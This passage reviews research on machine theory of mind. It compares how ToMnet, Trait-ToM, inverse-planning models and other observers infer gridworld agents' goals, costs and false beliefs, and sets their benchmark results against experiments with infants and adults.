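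Two-year-olds reason similarly about people's motives. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which one puppet could make a toy play music on the first attempt and another needed several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet, but they judged the less competent one nicer, which makes sense if refusing an easy favour shows less goodwill than refusing a hard one.

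An agent's path across a map can reveal both costs and rewards. In an experiment with adults, an agent crosses terrain of two colours on its way to a target and can pick up either of two packages. The model infers from one path that the blue terrain is easier to cross than the pink and that the white package is worth more than the orange one. Another paper, *The naïve utility calculus*, found that a model of this kind matches people's judgements better than simple models that infer only a goal.

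But different combinations of costs and rewards can often explain the same path. A person who takes the long way to a café may love the coffee or may enjoy the walk. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for other explanations only when this one fails. The observer of the mixed population made the same assumption when it treated a long walk to orange as proof of a low step cost and a preference for orange. If the population had included agents that gain 0.01 per step, some of them would have taken long walks for that gain rather than because they preferred orange.

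### Ten-month-olds and the price of a goal

Ten-month-old infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) used this tendency to test whether infants judge how much an agent values a goal by the effort the agent makes to reach it.

The infants watched animations of a round character and two others, shown as a square and a triangle in the paper's illustrations. Barriers of different heights fell between the round character and the one it was approaching. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a high one. It therefore reached and refused each of them equally often. If the character compares reward with cost, the square is worth jumping the low barrier but not the medium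 one, and the triangle is worth jumping the medium barrier but not the high one.

In the test, the round character stood midway between the other two on level ground and went to one of them repeatedly. The infants looked longer when it chose the one for which it had made less effort.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, lower-value choice | Looking time, higher-value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
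| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the result over all 80 infants was strong (p < 0.001). Liu and colleagues specified the direction of the difference in advance for the second and third experiments but not the first, and they preregistered the third.

Liu and colleagues varied the obstacle because effort usually comes with more visible differences. A higher barrier means a longer and faster jump, so the second experiment used ramps of different steepness to control for distance and speed. In both experiments the character had to go higher to reach the goal it valued more, so in the third it jumped across gaps of different widths, always to the same height and for the same time. No single visible feature explains all three results, which supports the idea that the infants used a more general concept of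 cost. Liu and colleagues also compared computational models, and only the one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for both these findings and earlier ones.

It is less clear what kind of cost the infants had in mind. Liu and colleagues say it could be physical work or the feeling of effort, and they leave open whether infants also consider risk. Risk may matter in the third experiment, because the infants had first watched a ball roll into each gap and shatter.

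Infants could also get the right answer in all three experiments in a simpler way. The round character crossed the medium obstacle for the triangle but refused the same obstacle for the square, which shows that it prefers the triangle, even to an observer who doesn't know that a high barrier takes more effort than a low one. This comparison takes more than counting visits, because an infant must remember which obstacle the character refused each time, but it takes less than the full calculation. To test which method infants use, a study could avoid showing the character facing the same obstacle for both goals. For instance, the character could jump a low barrier for the square and refuse a slightly higher one, then jump a much higher barrier for the triangle.

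Rabinowitz and colleagues compare ToMnet's inferences about the mixed population with this ability in children. The two are similar, but ToMnet's test grids came from the same distribution as its training grids. *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used 3D animations to give an extended version of ToMnet a test modelled on Liu and colleagues' experiments. After four videos of an agent accepting some obstacles and refusing others, the network had to give a higher surprise rating to a video of the agent choosing its less preferred object than to one of it choosing its favourite. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

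When its training included every kind of trial, the network scored 89%, about the same as individual people (87%). Shu and colleagues then trained it on other tests of goals and efficient movement, without any trials about costs and rewards. It scored 95% on trials where a harder obstacle stood in front of the less preferred object, but only 55%, barely above chance, when both objects were equally easy to reach. It could succeed on the first kind of trial by predicting that the agent would avoid the harder obstacle, a shortcut Shu and colleagues had seen it use elsewhere. The second kind required inferring from the earlier videos which object the agent valued more. An observer with a built-in planner scored 100% on the first kind and 83% on the second.

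## Telling apart types of trained agents and what they can see

In the ToMnet experiments described so far, the agents followed rules that Rabinowitz and colleagues had written. In later experiments, the agents were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, so nobody had specified how they would behave. Each agent also saw only part of the grid or none of it, so an observer predicting its moves must consider what it knows as well as what it wants.

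### Blind, reactive and remembering agents

The grids were like the earlier ones, but with up to six walls and a subgoal as well as the four objects. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and another 1 for taking its preferred object. Taking any other object earned nothing and ended the episode, so the best plan was to visit the subgoal first and then find the preferred object. The penalty was only 0.005 per step, or 0.25 for fifty steps, so even a long search was worthwhile.

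Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three species of agent. Blind agents had a memory but received only their last action and reward, so they could detect a wall only by the penalty for walking into it. Reactive agents had no memory and chose each move from what they currently saw in a 5 × 5 window of cells around them. Remembering agents had the same window and a memory.

ToMnet trained on 120 agents, made from ten networks of each species, and was tested on another 120, made from networks with new random starting weights. Each network supplied four agents that preferred different objects. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained each network once and made the four versions by relabelling the objects in its input, so that an agent trained to take blue would treat pink as if it were blue. The test therefore covers 30 independently trained networks. These were fairly good ones, since the researchers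 had trained 33 networks of each species and kept the 20 that earned the most.

For each agent, ToMnet received four past episodes and the first part of a current one. This input showed the whole grid but did not label the agent's type. ToMnet made different predictions for agents that all preferred pink and started from the same position, based on their earlier behavior. It predicted that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn, a reactive agent would take whatever object it came across, and a remembering agent would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

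### What past episodes and the current one contribute

To find out which information ToMnet needed, Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained versions without the character embedding (from past episodes), without the mental-state embedding (from the current episode), or without either. The table gives their losses on the test agents, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Neither | Character only | Mental state only | Both |
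|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Object taken | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Cells visited | 2.53 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.04 |

Without either embedding, ToMnet's loss on the next action was 1.12, which means it typically gave the agent's actual move a probability of about 33%. With both embeddings, this probability rose to 48%. The character embedding alone lowered the loss by 0.26 and the mental-state embedding alone by 0.14. Together they lowered it by 0.39, almost exactly the sum, so they seem to carry largely separate information about the next action.

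The object an agent takes depends mostly on its stable traits. Once ToMnet has the character embedding, adding the current episode improves its prediction of the object only from 0.16 to 0.14. This makes sense because an agent prefers the same object across grids, while its next move also depends on where it has already looked.

The losses do not fully justify the names of the two embeddings. The "mental state" embedding summarises the current path, but a path can also reveal a stable trait. For example, an agent that passes within a few cells of its favourite object without turning towards it is probably blind.

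Another test replaced one of ToMnet's two summaries of an agent, the character embedding or the mental-state embedding, with another agent's. Swapping the character embedding raised ToMnet's loss in predicting the next action from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than the 1.61 for treating every action as equally likely. Swapping the mental-state embedding raised the loss to 1.20. ToMnet therefore relied heavily on both summaries.

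### Making the embedding readable

A character embedding of two numbers was enough for the planning agents, but for the trained agents ToMnet learned poorly with two. It learned well with eight, though Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no pattern in the eight-number embeddings.

They solved this with an information bottleneck, which penalises the embedding for carrying information. The character net no longer outputs eight exact numbers. For each one, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the prediction net receives a random draw from that bell curve. The penalty for each number is β times

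½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

(This β is a weight on the penalty and is unrelated to rationality.) The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every agent, because the number is then pure noise and carries no information about the agent. Suppose ToMnet uses one number to mark a species, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The expression in the formula is then about 2.3, so the penalty at the final β of 0.01 is about 0.023. Using the number lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction losses by more than that. Spreading one fact over several numbers tends to raise the penalty without improving the predictions.

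After training with the bottleneck, four of the eight numbers were pure noise. Two of the others separated the three species, and the remaining two separated the four preferred objects. ToMnet had not received labels for species or preferred objects.

For blind agents, the two numbers for the preferred object also went back to noise. A blind agent's preference can't show in its behaviour, because it can't detect which object it is about to step on. Rabinowitz and colleagues made the four versions by relabelling the objects, which makes no difference to a network that never receives them as input. The four agents therefore have the same policy, even though the experimenter's records list four different preferences.

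The embedding also showed that the reactive agents fell into two clusters, which Rabinowitz and colleagues hadn't known. To find out how the clusters differed, they used ToMnet to predict what an agent at the centre of each would do in every cell of a grid, and compared the predictions. Agents in one cluster followed walls by the right-hand rule, which takes them anticlockwise round the grid, while agents in the other followed the left-hand rule and went clockwise.

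Following a wall is a sensible way to explore for an agent that can't remember where it has been, and the wall can be on its left or its right. Which side a network used presumably depended on chance differences in training. ToMnet separated left-wall followers from right-wall followers, but people still had to interpret the clusters. The balloon test classified a wall-follower as a device, but these agents learned to follow walls because it earned them reward, so the same movement can be both a reaction and a means to a goal.

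### When the agent misses a change

An agent with a limited view can be wrong about where things are. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to check whether children understand this. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has separated what Sally believes from what is true.

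Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test into the grid. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places. The agent could respond at once if the objects were in view. Otherwise it didn't know about the swap, so its next move stayed the same. For this experiment, they trained ToMnet on 40 remembering agents with 5 × 5 windows and tested it on 40 new ones.

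In the hand-made version of the test, an agent sees its preferred blue object on the left, and the experimenters then move the agent along a fixed path to the subgoal, where the objects may swap. After a swap, the agent's probability of turning back to the left drops sharply if the blue object's old place is within two cells, where the agent can see that the object has gone, but doesn't change if the place is further away. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it was shown every swap. An observer that confused its own knowledge with the agent's would have predicted that the agent would go to the object's new location.

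Rabinowitz and colleagues then checked this in ordinary random grids, using episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way to the subgoal. For each one, they compared the agent's action probabilities with and without a swap, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the average of ln(P/M) under P. The divergence is 0 if the swap changes nothing and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. If an agent goes left 90% of the time and up 10% without a swap, but left 10% and up 90% after one, the divergence is 0.37.

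The agents' next moves often changed after a swap within two cells of them and didn't change after one further away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same trend but fell off more gradually, so it predicted some reaction to swaps that the agents couldn't have seen. This was an error, because every agent in this experiment had the same window. If the agents' windows had differed in size, such predictions could have been reasonable, because an observer that isn't sure how far an agent sees should average over the possibilities.

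ToMnet also correctly predicted that a swap the agent didn't see would change the agent's path later. An agent that goes back for its object and doesn't find it has to start searching again.

In another version, the agents had windows ranging from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 cells, and ToMnet had to infer from past episodes how far each one could see. It again correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents with wide windows more. But agents with 3 × 3 windows reacted much more strongly to a swap right next to them than agents with 9 × 9 windows did. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent with a small window may lose sight of an object after a single step, so it has to react at once, while an agent with a larger one can wait. One agent with a 5 × 5 window hardly responded when its favourite object appeared directly above it, and went for it only after the following step. ToMnet had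 learned from agents that really were slow to respond, but an observer with a hand-written optimal planner might have concluded that this agent hadn't noticed the object or didn't want it.

In a control experiment, ToMnet was trained on the same agents, but only in episodes without swaps. Its predictions about swaps in the test were qualitatively identical to those of the ToMnet trained with swaps. It had therefore learned something from ordinary episodes that carried over to swaps, rather than simply memorising how agents respond to them.

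### Predicting what agents would report

The ToMnet predictions described so far were only about what agents would do. To have it predict beliefs directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents whose beliefs they could record. They gave each agent's network an extra output, trained to estimate where every object was. For each object, this output is a list of 122 probabilities, one for each of the 121 cells and one for the object being absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these lists from the agent's movements.

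ToMnet predicted that a swap the agent could see would change its reported beliefs and that an unseen swap wouldn't. It also predicted that agents with narrow windows would hold false beliefs more often, again with a soft boundary. With the bottleneck, its character embedding separated agents by field of view and by preferred object. Blind agents and those with 3 × 3 windows were easy to tell apart, but agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows overlapped, presumably because they behave almost alike and an observer can infer field of view only from its effect on behavior.

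The beliefs that agents report may not be the ones that guide their choices. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that the reports and choices come from the same memory, but the report is not used to choose the next move. An agent could therefore report one location and act on another. They also doubt that the method would scale, because it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training, and nobody could predict another's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

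### An understanding of belief, or a rule about distance?

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe ToMnet as having "an implicit understanding" that agents act on their own representations of the world. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) list this experiment among those that a network might pass with a shortcut, such as a rule about positions and distances, though they don't say that ToMnet used one. Other researchers raised similar doubts about an experiment in which low-ranking chimpanzees seemed to take into account which food a dominant animal could see, replying that simpler cues might explain the chimpanzees' choices.

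*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the general problem with the mirror test, in which an animal is taken to recognise itself if it sees a mark on its face in a mirror and touches its own face. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass the test without recognising itself.

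The distance rule is a plausible alternative explanation for ToMnet's results because each agent sees only a square window centred on itself, so it sees a change exactly when the change is near. An observer that had learned "what happens more than two cells away doesn't affect the next move" would pass the swap test. It could learn this from ordinary episodes, in which agents ignore distant objects they haven't yet seen, so the control without swaps doesn't rule this out. The hand-made test measures how much a swap changes the predicted probability of turning back, and an observer that ignored all distant cells would also predict no change.

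A single fixed distance can't explain all the results, though. In the mixed population, the observer has to infer a different distance for each agent from past episodes. To predict where an agent that missed the swap will go, rather than just that the swap won't affect it, the observer also needs the place where the agent last saw its object, which is in the earlier part of the episode but no longer in the current grid. An observer that combined all this would come close to tracking what the agent has seen and what it will do as a result, and on Dennett's view attributing a belief may involve little more than that.

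Placing an opaque wall between the agent and an object one cell away would separate the two explanations, because the agent could not see a swap of that object despite being close to it. An observer that tracked what agents see should predict no reaction to the swap, while one that used distance should predict a strong reaction.

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this kind, based on the experiments with chimpanzees. A player and a stronger opponent face each other across five boxes. One box holds a large treat and another holds a small one. The opponent goes for the best treat it knows about and wins any contest for a box, so the player should take the large treat only if the opponent won't go to that box. While the experimenter places and moves the treats, an opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. What the opponent knows therefore depends on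 when the wall was there. The opponent's distance from the boxes never changes.

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which gives nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues trained a network with a memory but no special parts for modelling others. It chose correctly at least 97% of the time on the combinations it had trained on. When trained only on trials without an opponent and trials with a fully informed one, it did badly with opponents that were ignorant or mistaken.

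Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn shallow patterns. But that training didn't require it to learn anything else, because "take the small treat when there is an opponent" is always right if every opponent knows where both treats are. A child who had only met well-informed people might make the same mistake.

Stronger evidence comes from a follow-up by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. They divided the problem into small steps, such as noticing treats, working out when the opponent can see, and updating its beliefs. With hand-written rules for every step, the program was always right. They then replaced one step at a time with a small network, which had to learn from whether the program's final choice was correct. The training now included some opponents that had missed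 a treat.

Working out when the opponent could see was the step that generalised worst. When a network trained on the simpler cases handled this step, the program was right in only 40–52% of the complex cases, which included all the false beliefs, compared with 20% for guessing. Yet the rule is very simple, since it depends only on whether the wall is there at each moment. Using the same network for the program's own view and the opponent's, as a person might imagine being in someone else's place, didn't reliably help.

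ToMnet had far more training than these networks and predicted many different agents. But these networks show that a network can get a whole set of cases right without learning the simple rule about seeing that produced them. ToMnet's results are strong evidence that it can predict agents with false beliefs in grids like those it trained on, but only weak evidence that it would do so where visibility works differently.

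Aru and colleagues recommend looking inside such networks. A researcher could train a simple classifier to read an agent's belief from the observer's internal activity, then remove the part of that activity that carries the belief. If the observer still passes the test, it was probably using a shortcut, or at least didn't depend on that part.

### Traits that change how the observer predicts

In ToMnet, the character embedding is just one more input to the prediction net. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, gave an agent's traits a more direct influence. In their observer, Trait-ToM, a second network uses the agent's past episodes to compute some of the weights of the prediction net itself. These weights change whenever the observer receives new past episodes, while the rest stay fixed after training. In a single layer, the difference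 is

trait as an input: output = W × situation + V × trait

trait as weights: output = W(trait) × situation

If a swap happens four cells away, an agent with a 9 × 9 window should react and one with a 3 × 3 window shouldn't. When the trait is an input to a single layer, it adds the same amount to the prediction whether or not there was a swap, so the layer can't predict a reaction from only the first agent. Using the trait as the layer's weights makes this possible. ToMnet's prediction net has several layers, so it can also learn how the trait and the swap interact, but Trait-ToM has this kind of interaction built in.

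Nguyen and colleagues tested both observers in a grid with keys and doors in four colours, where each agent wants to pick up the key in its favourite colour and take it to the matching door. Some agents search by wandering at random. Others guess where the object is, go there to check, and guess again if they were wrong. Four colours, two ways of searching and four fields of view make 32 types. After seeing three past episodes, the observer had to predict the agent's next action and its current intention, which was to find something, go to it or pick it up. Unlike the original ToMnet, both observers received the true intentions and favourite colours as labels in training.

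In one condition, the observers trained on all the types mixed together. In the other two, they trained on one type at a time, for 30,000 rounds each, without returning to earlier types. The table shows how often they identified the right intention.

| Training order | Agents in the test | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Wanderers | 88% | 91% |
| Mixed | Guessers | 76% | 82% |
| Guessers first | Wanderers | 53% | 56% |
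| Guessers first | Guessers | 53% | 56% |
| Wanderers first | Wanderers | 37% | 47% |
| Wanderers first | Guessers | 47% | 55% |

Trait-ToM does better in every row, but the order of training matters much more than the observer's design. ToMnet's 37% is barely better than choosing among the three intentions at random. An observer that learns about one type at a time and can't go back to earlier types loses much of what it learned about them. People usually get to know others one at a time too. The two observers were closer at predicting the next action. With mixed training, they predicted the guessers' moves correctly 60% and 61% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

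The weights that Trait-ToM computed clustered by search strategy and field of view, although neither was used as a label. The weights for wanderers and guessers with 9 × 9 windows were close together. An agent that can see most of the room hardly needs to search, so its search strategy rarely shows.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a swap test, in which the doors could change places after the agent had picked up its key. For each field of view, they measured the correlation between the predicted and true effects of a swap on the agent's path.

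| Field of view | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.850 | 0.864 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. The test doesn't settle the question about distance either, because the effect of a swap again depends on how far away it happens, and both observers had seen swaps in training.

They then used the observers to advise an agent with a 3 × 3 window that might have missed a swap. The assistant saw the whole grid and could tell the agent what to do, but each piece of advice carried a penalty, so it had to predict when the agent was about to make a mistake. In the simpler version, the assistant predicted the agent's goal and next move, worked out the best move for that goal, and gave advice only if the two moves differed. A version that used reinforcement learning to learn when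 to help did better. This second assistant helped more agents succeed, and gave less advice, with Trait-ToM's predictions than with ToMnet's.

The same group later described the swap test as too easy. In Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023), the agent passes through three rooms, and the observer sees only the room the agent is in. The agent starts among some keys, walks through a room of distracting balls, and finds a box whose colour indicates which key to fetch. The keys may change places while it is away. When it returns, the observer sees their new positions but must remember the old ones, because the agent will head for the place where it last saw the right key. A rule about distance isn't enough, since the observer can no longer tell from the current room where that place is.

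A new observer that stores individual moments and looks up the relevant ones predicted the agent's path more accurately than ToMnet. In the examples that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the new observer drew mainly on the agent's first visit to the keys and the moment the agent found the box. Those are the right moments for inferring what the agent believes and wants, but only deleting them and repeating the prediction would show whether the observer's predictions depended on them.

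## Comparing learned observers with infants and adults

ToMnet was tested on grids like those it was trained on, so its scores don't show whether its expectations about agents carry over to new situations, as people's do. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests for such expectations with tasks adapted from experiments on infants.

### Eight videos and two endings

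Each episode begins with eight short videos of a coloured shape moving through a grid, seen from above. Two alternative endings follow, one expected and one unexpected. The model predicts each moment of a video from the one before, and its largest prediction error serves as the measure of surprise. It passes if this error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | First eight videos | Expected ending | Unexpected ending |
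|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Agent picks the same one of two objects, in about the same place | Objects swap places, agent follows its object | Objects swap places, agent goes to the old place |
| Agent-specific goal | Agent picks the same object in varying places | A new agent picks the other object | The same agent picks the other object |
| Blocked goal | Agent picks the same object in varying places | Its object is walled in, it picks the other | Both objects are open, it picks the other |
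| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | Agent fetches the key only if the barrier is in the way | Agent fetches the key needlessly |
| Efficient movement | Agent goes round a wall to an object | The wall moves, agent takes the new shortest route | The wall moves, agent takes a needless detour |
| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same curved paths with no wall there | This agent makes another detour | A previously efficient agent makes a detour |

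The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos than the expected one does. In the preference task, for example, the agent in the unexpected ending follows its old path to the old place. A model that only compares appearances will therefore tend to choose wrongly.

Before the test, models train on 28,000 simpler episodes that contain only expected endings. In some, an agent walks to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. No training episode requires the agent to walk across the grid to a favourite object, so a model has to combine what it learned from these two kinds of episode.

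### What the baselines learned instead

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modelled on ToMnet. Two predict the agent's next move, one from an unordered collection of moments in the eight videos and the other from the moments in order. The third predicts the next video frame.

| Score (%) | Moves, unordered | Moves, in order | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26 | 48 | 48 |
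| Agent-specific goal | 49 | 48 | 50 |
| Blocked goal | 77 | 82 | 74 |
| Efficient movement, old path | 94 | 93 | 99 |
| Efficient movement, equal duration | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Inefficient agent | 74 | 57 | 50 |
| Instrumental, no barrier | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 55 | 78 | 77 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 47 | 57 | 63 |

The 26% in the first row is more informative than a score at chance, because it means the network usually predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two networks tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had chosen before.

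The high scores with no barrier come from the simple rule that agents go straight to the object. This rule fails when a barrier encloses the object and the agent needs the key.

A model could also pass the blocked-goal task without representing preferences. If it predicts that an agent is equally likely to go to any object it can reach, it assigns a probability of 100% when only one object is reachable and 50% to each when both are. Its surprise is therefore always higher for the ending with both objects reachable, which the task counts as correct.

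These failures don't mean that the networks had learned their training data badly. When Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, retrained them, the two that predict moves had an average error of about 0.8% of the maximum on training episodes they had not seen. (The one that reads moments in order did worse on choosing between two nearby objects.)

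The training population explains the failure on the inefficient-agent task, because every agent in it took the shortest route. Even an ideal Bayesian observer that had learned this population exactly would find a detour equally surprising from either agent and score 50%. The preference failure is harder to explain this way, because the training episodes did show agents choosing the same object wherever it was.

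### How infants did

Stojnić and colleagues showed the six tasks to 58 eleven-month-olds over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants in each task, and measured how long they looked at each ending. The infants looked significantly longer at the unexpected ending in the preference task (p = 0.049) and the efficient-movement task (p = 0.008). An earlier experiment with 26 infants gave the same two results.

Infants' looking times did not differ significantly in the other four tasks. When a new agent appeared, infants tended to look longer at the supposedly expected ending (p = 0.07), perhaps because the new agent appeared only there. In the blocked-goal task, the rearranged walls may have made the grid look like a different place. The key may have been too unfamiliar, since earlier studies had shown infants tools they understood, such as a cloth they could pull to bring a toy closer.

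Infants saw the inefficient agent take either a direct route or another detour. They didn't look significantly longer at the detour (p = 0.12), but their responses to this agent also didn't differ significantly from their responses to the efficient agent (p = 0.48). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants by default expect both agents to act efficiently. Two non-significant results are weak support for that, although an earlier study had found such an expectation in some circumstances.

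The clearest difference between infants and networks is in the preference task, where infants expected the agent to follow the object and none of the networks did. Stojnić and colleagues calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all six tasks. The distances were 0.30 for the video network, 0.32 for the network that reads moves in order and 0.49 for the third network. A hypothetical observer that is always equally surprised by both endings had a distance of only 0.14. It came closest because infants showed little difference in surprise between the endings on most tasks, so a small distance from infants doesn't show that an observer understands agents.

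### Later attempts

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning. For each agent, the observer estimates preferences and a rationality parameter β, and updates both estimates after every video. Its surprise score rises if the agent's apparent goal or efficiency changes, or if a movement is improbable under every explanation.

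A simplified version shows how this handles three of the tasks. Suppose the observer starts as if it had seen an agent choose each of two objects once. After the agent visits blue eight times, the observer gives blue a probability of 0.9 as the next goal. If the agent then goes to red, the probability of red rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, a change of about 0.9. The change is only about 0.5 for a new agent, and there is no change if blue is walled in, because the observer already predicted red. Similarly, eight detours across open ground lower the observer's estimate of the agent's β, so a ninth is not surprising.

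Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer, which compares the changed parts of each frame. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, built IRENE, a network that receives the position, shape and colour of each entity in the grid and the spatial relations between entities.

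| Score (%) | Inverse planning | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 100 | 81 | 49 |
| Agent-specific goal | 99 | 49 | 75 |
| Blocked goal | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Efficient movement, old path | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| Efficient movement, equal duration | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Inefficient agent | 97 | 34 | 86 |
| Instrumental, no barrier | 99 | 98 | 78 |
| Instrumental, harmless barrier | 97 | 92 | 52 |
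| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 100 | 64 | 84 |

Inverse planning nearly solves the benchmark, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hand-coded the grid's rules and the planner, and gave the observer exact positions instead of images. They also used synthetic episodes to tune how the observer combines its three kinds of surprise. Bortoletto and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because those episodes resembled the test. The result still shows that an observer with the right assumptions can learn enough about an agent from eight videos to do well on the benchmark.

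Neither of the newer networks does well on every task, and some of their successes are doubtful. The video transformer associates agents with favourite objects. But in 47% of instrumental episodes, it at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key, even though the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been next to the agent.

IRENE scores 75% on agent-specific goals, which is odd because it scores at chance on preferences. When Bortoletto and colleagues gave it only the relations between neighbouring things, its score on agent-specific goals rose to 98%, while preferences stayed at 50%. Both efficient-movement scores fell below 40%, meaning that this version usually gave the efficient path the higher surprise score. It may have passed the agent-specific task by reacting to the new agent's appearance rather than linking goals to agents.

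Bortoletto and colleagues attribute IRENE's low scores with a harmless barrier to a change in its predictions: it stopped predicting that the agent would go straight to the object. Their training experiments support this. When the training episodes about barriers were left out, the score with a harmless barrier rose from 52% to 93%, while their averages imply that the score with a blocking barrier fell from 84% to about 64%. But an observer that had learned what the key was for would pass both tests.

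*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a 2024 study that added more tasks about agents and objects and again found that neural networks had difficulty attributing goals.

### An observer with a human-like memory

The benchmark compares models with infants' looking times. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, instead had adults and a model predict what an agent would do next. The model uses instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. They presented a first version in 2020.

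The observer stores instances, each consisting of a situation, an action and its outcome. Recent and frequent instances come to mind more easily. Leaving out random noise, an instance's activation is

A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5)

where t is the present and the sum runs over the times t′ at which the observer met it. The probability of retrieving an instance is proportional to exp(A/τ), with τ about 0.35. Suppose an action led to a reward of 1 one step ago, and to 0 both four and nine steps ago. The activations are 0 and ln(1/2 + 1/3) = −0.18, so the observer recalls the reward with a probability of about 63%. It values the action at 0.63, although it failed two times out of three. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard settings from earlier work and didn't fit them to people's answers.

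The agents moved through 11 × 11 grids with four objects and the same rewards and penalties as ToMnet's first planners, but they learned by trial and error over 500 episodes. Nguyen and Gonzalez varied how tempting the wrong objects were by controlling

Δ = distance to the favourite object − distance to the nearest other object

A grid was simple if Δ was at most 1 and complex if Δ was at least 4. In a third condition, the positions were random. The observer watched complete paths by 100 agents in each condition, then predicted each agent's first move and final object in a new grid. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

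| Grid | First move correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55% | 60% |
| Random | 45% | 53% |
| Complex | 34% | 35% |

Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. In complex grids, the agents often took a nearby object instead of their favourite, which made them harder to predict. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the object the agent took, so an observer that knew the agent's favourite and predicted it would still be wrong whenever the agent took a closer one.

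For comparison, 198 people watched 20 episodes and made the same predictions in six new grids, two of each kind. They also did worse in complex grids than in simple ones, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the model's in any condition. Their scores on questionnaires about false beliefs and other people's perspectives didn't correlate with how well they predicted the agents.

This is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds. With margins this wide, the test could miss a fairly large difference. It also compared average accuracy rather than individual answers. Two observers who are each right half the time have the same average accuracy, but if their errors are independent, they are both right in only a quarter of the grids. The maze experiments with adults were stricter because they correlated the model's judgements with people's across individual animations. The model had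 also learned from 500 episodes of each agent, many more than people saw.

Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the model, but no people, a swap test like ToMnet's, with agents that noticed swaps within two cells. The model correctly predicted a change of destination after a visible swap, and little or none after a distant one, both for agents that learned by trial and error and for agents with the same kind of memory as the model. But it had received the distance of the swap as an input and had seen how agents behaved after swaps, so it could have succeeded by using a rule about distance.

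The observer failed with random agents. These agents seldom went back to the object's old place because they weren't looking for the object, but the observer treated this as a sign that they had seen the swap because it could not infer that an agent had no goal.

### Matching people and being right

An observer can match people's judgements and still be wrong about the agent. The baby benchmark can't measure this difference, because every episode has both an expected and an unexpected ending, and neither is what the agent "really" did. The choice of which ending counts as expected is based on earlier research with infants. A low score shows that a model lacks an expectation psychologists attribute to infants. In four of the six tasks, the infants who took the test didn't clearly show that expectation either.

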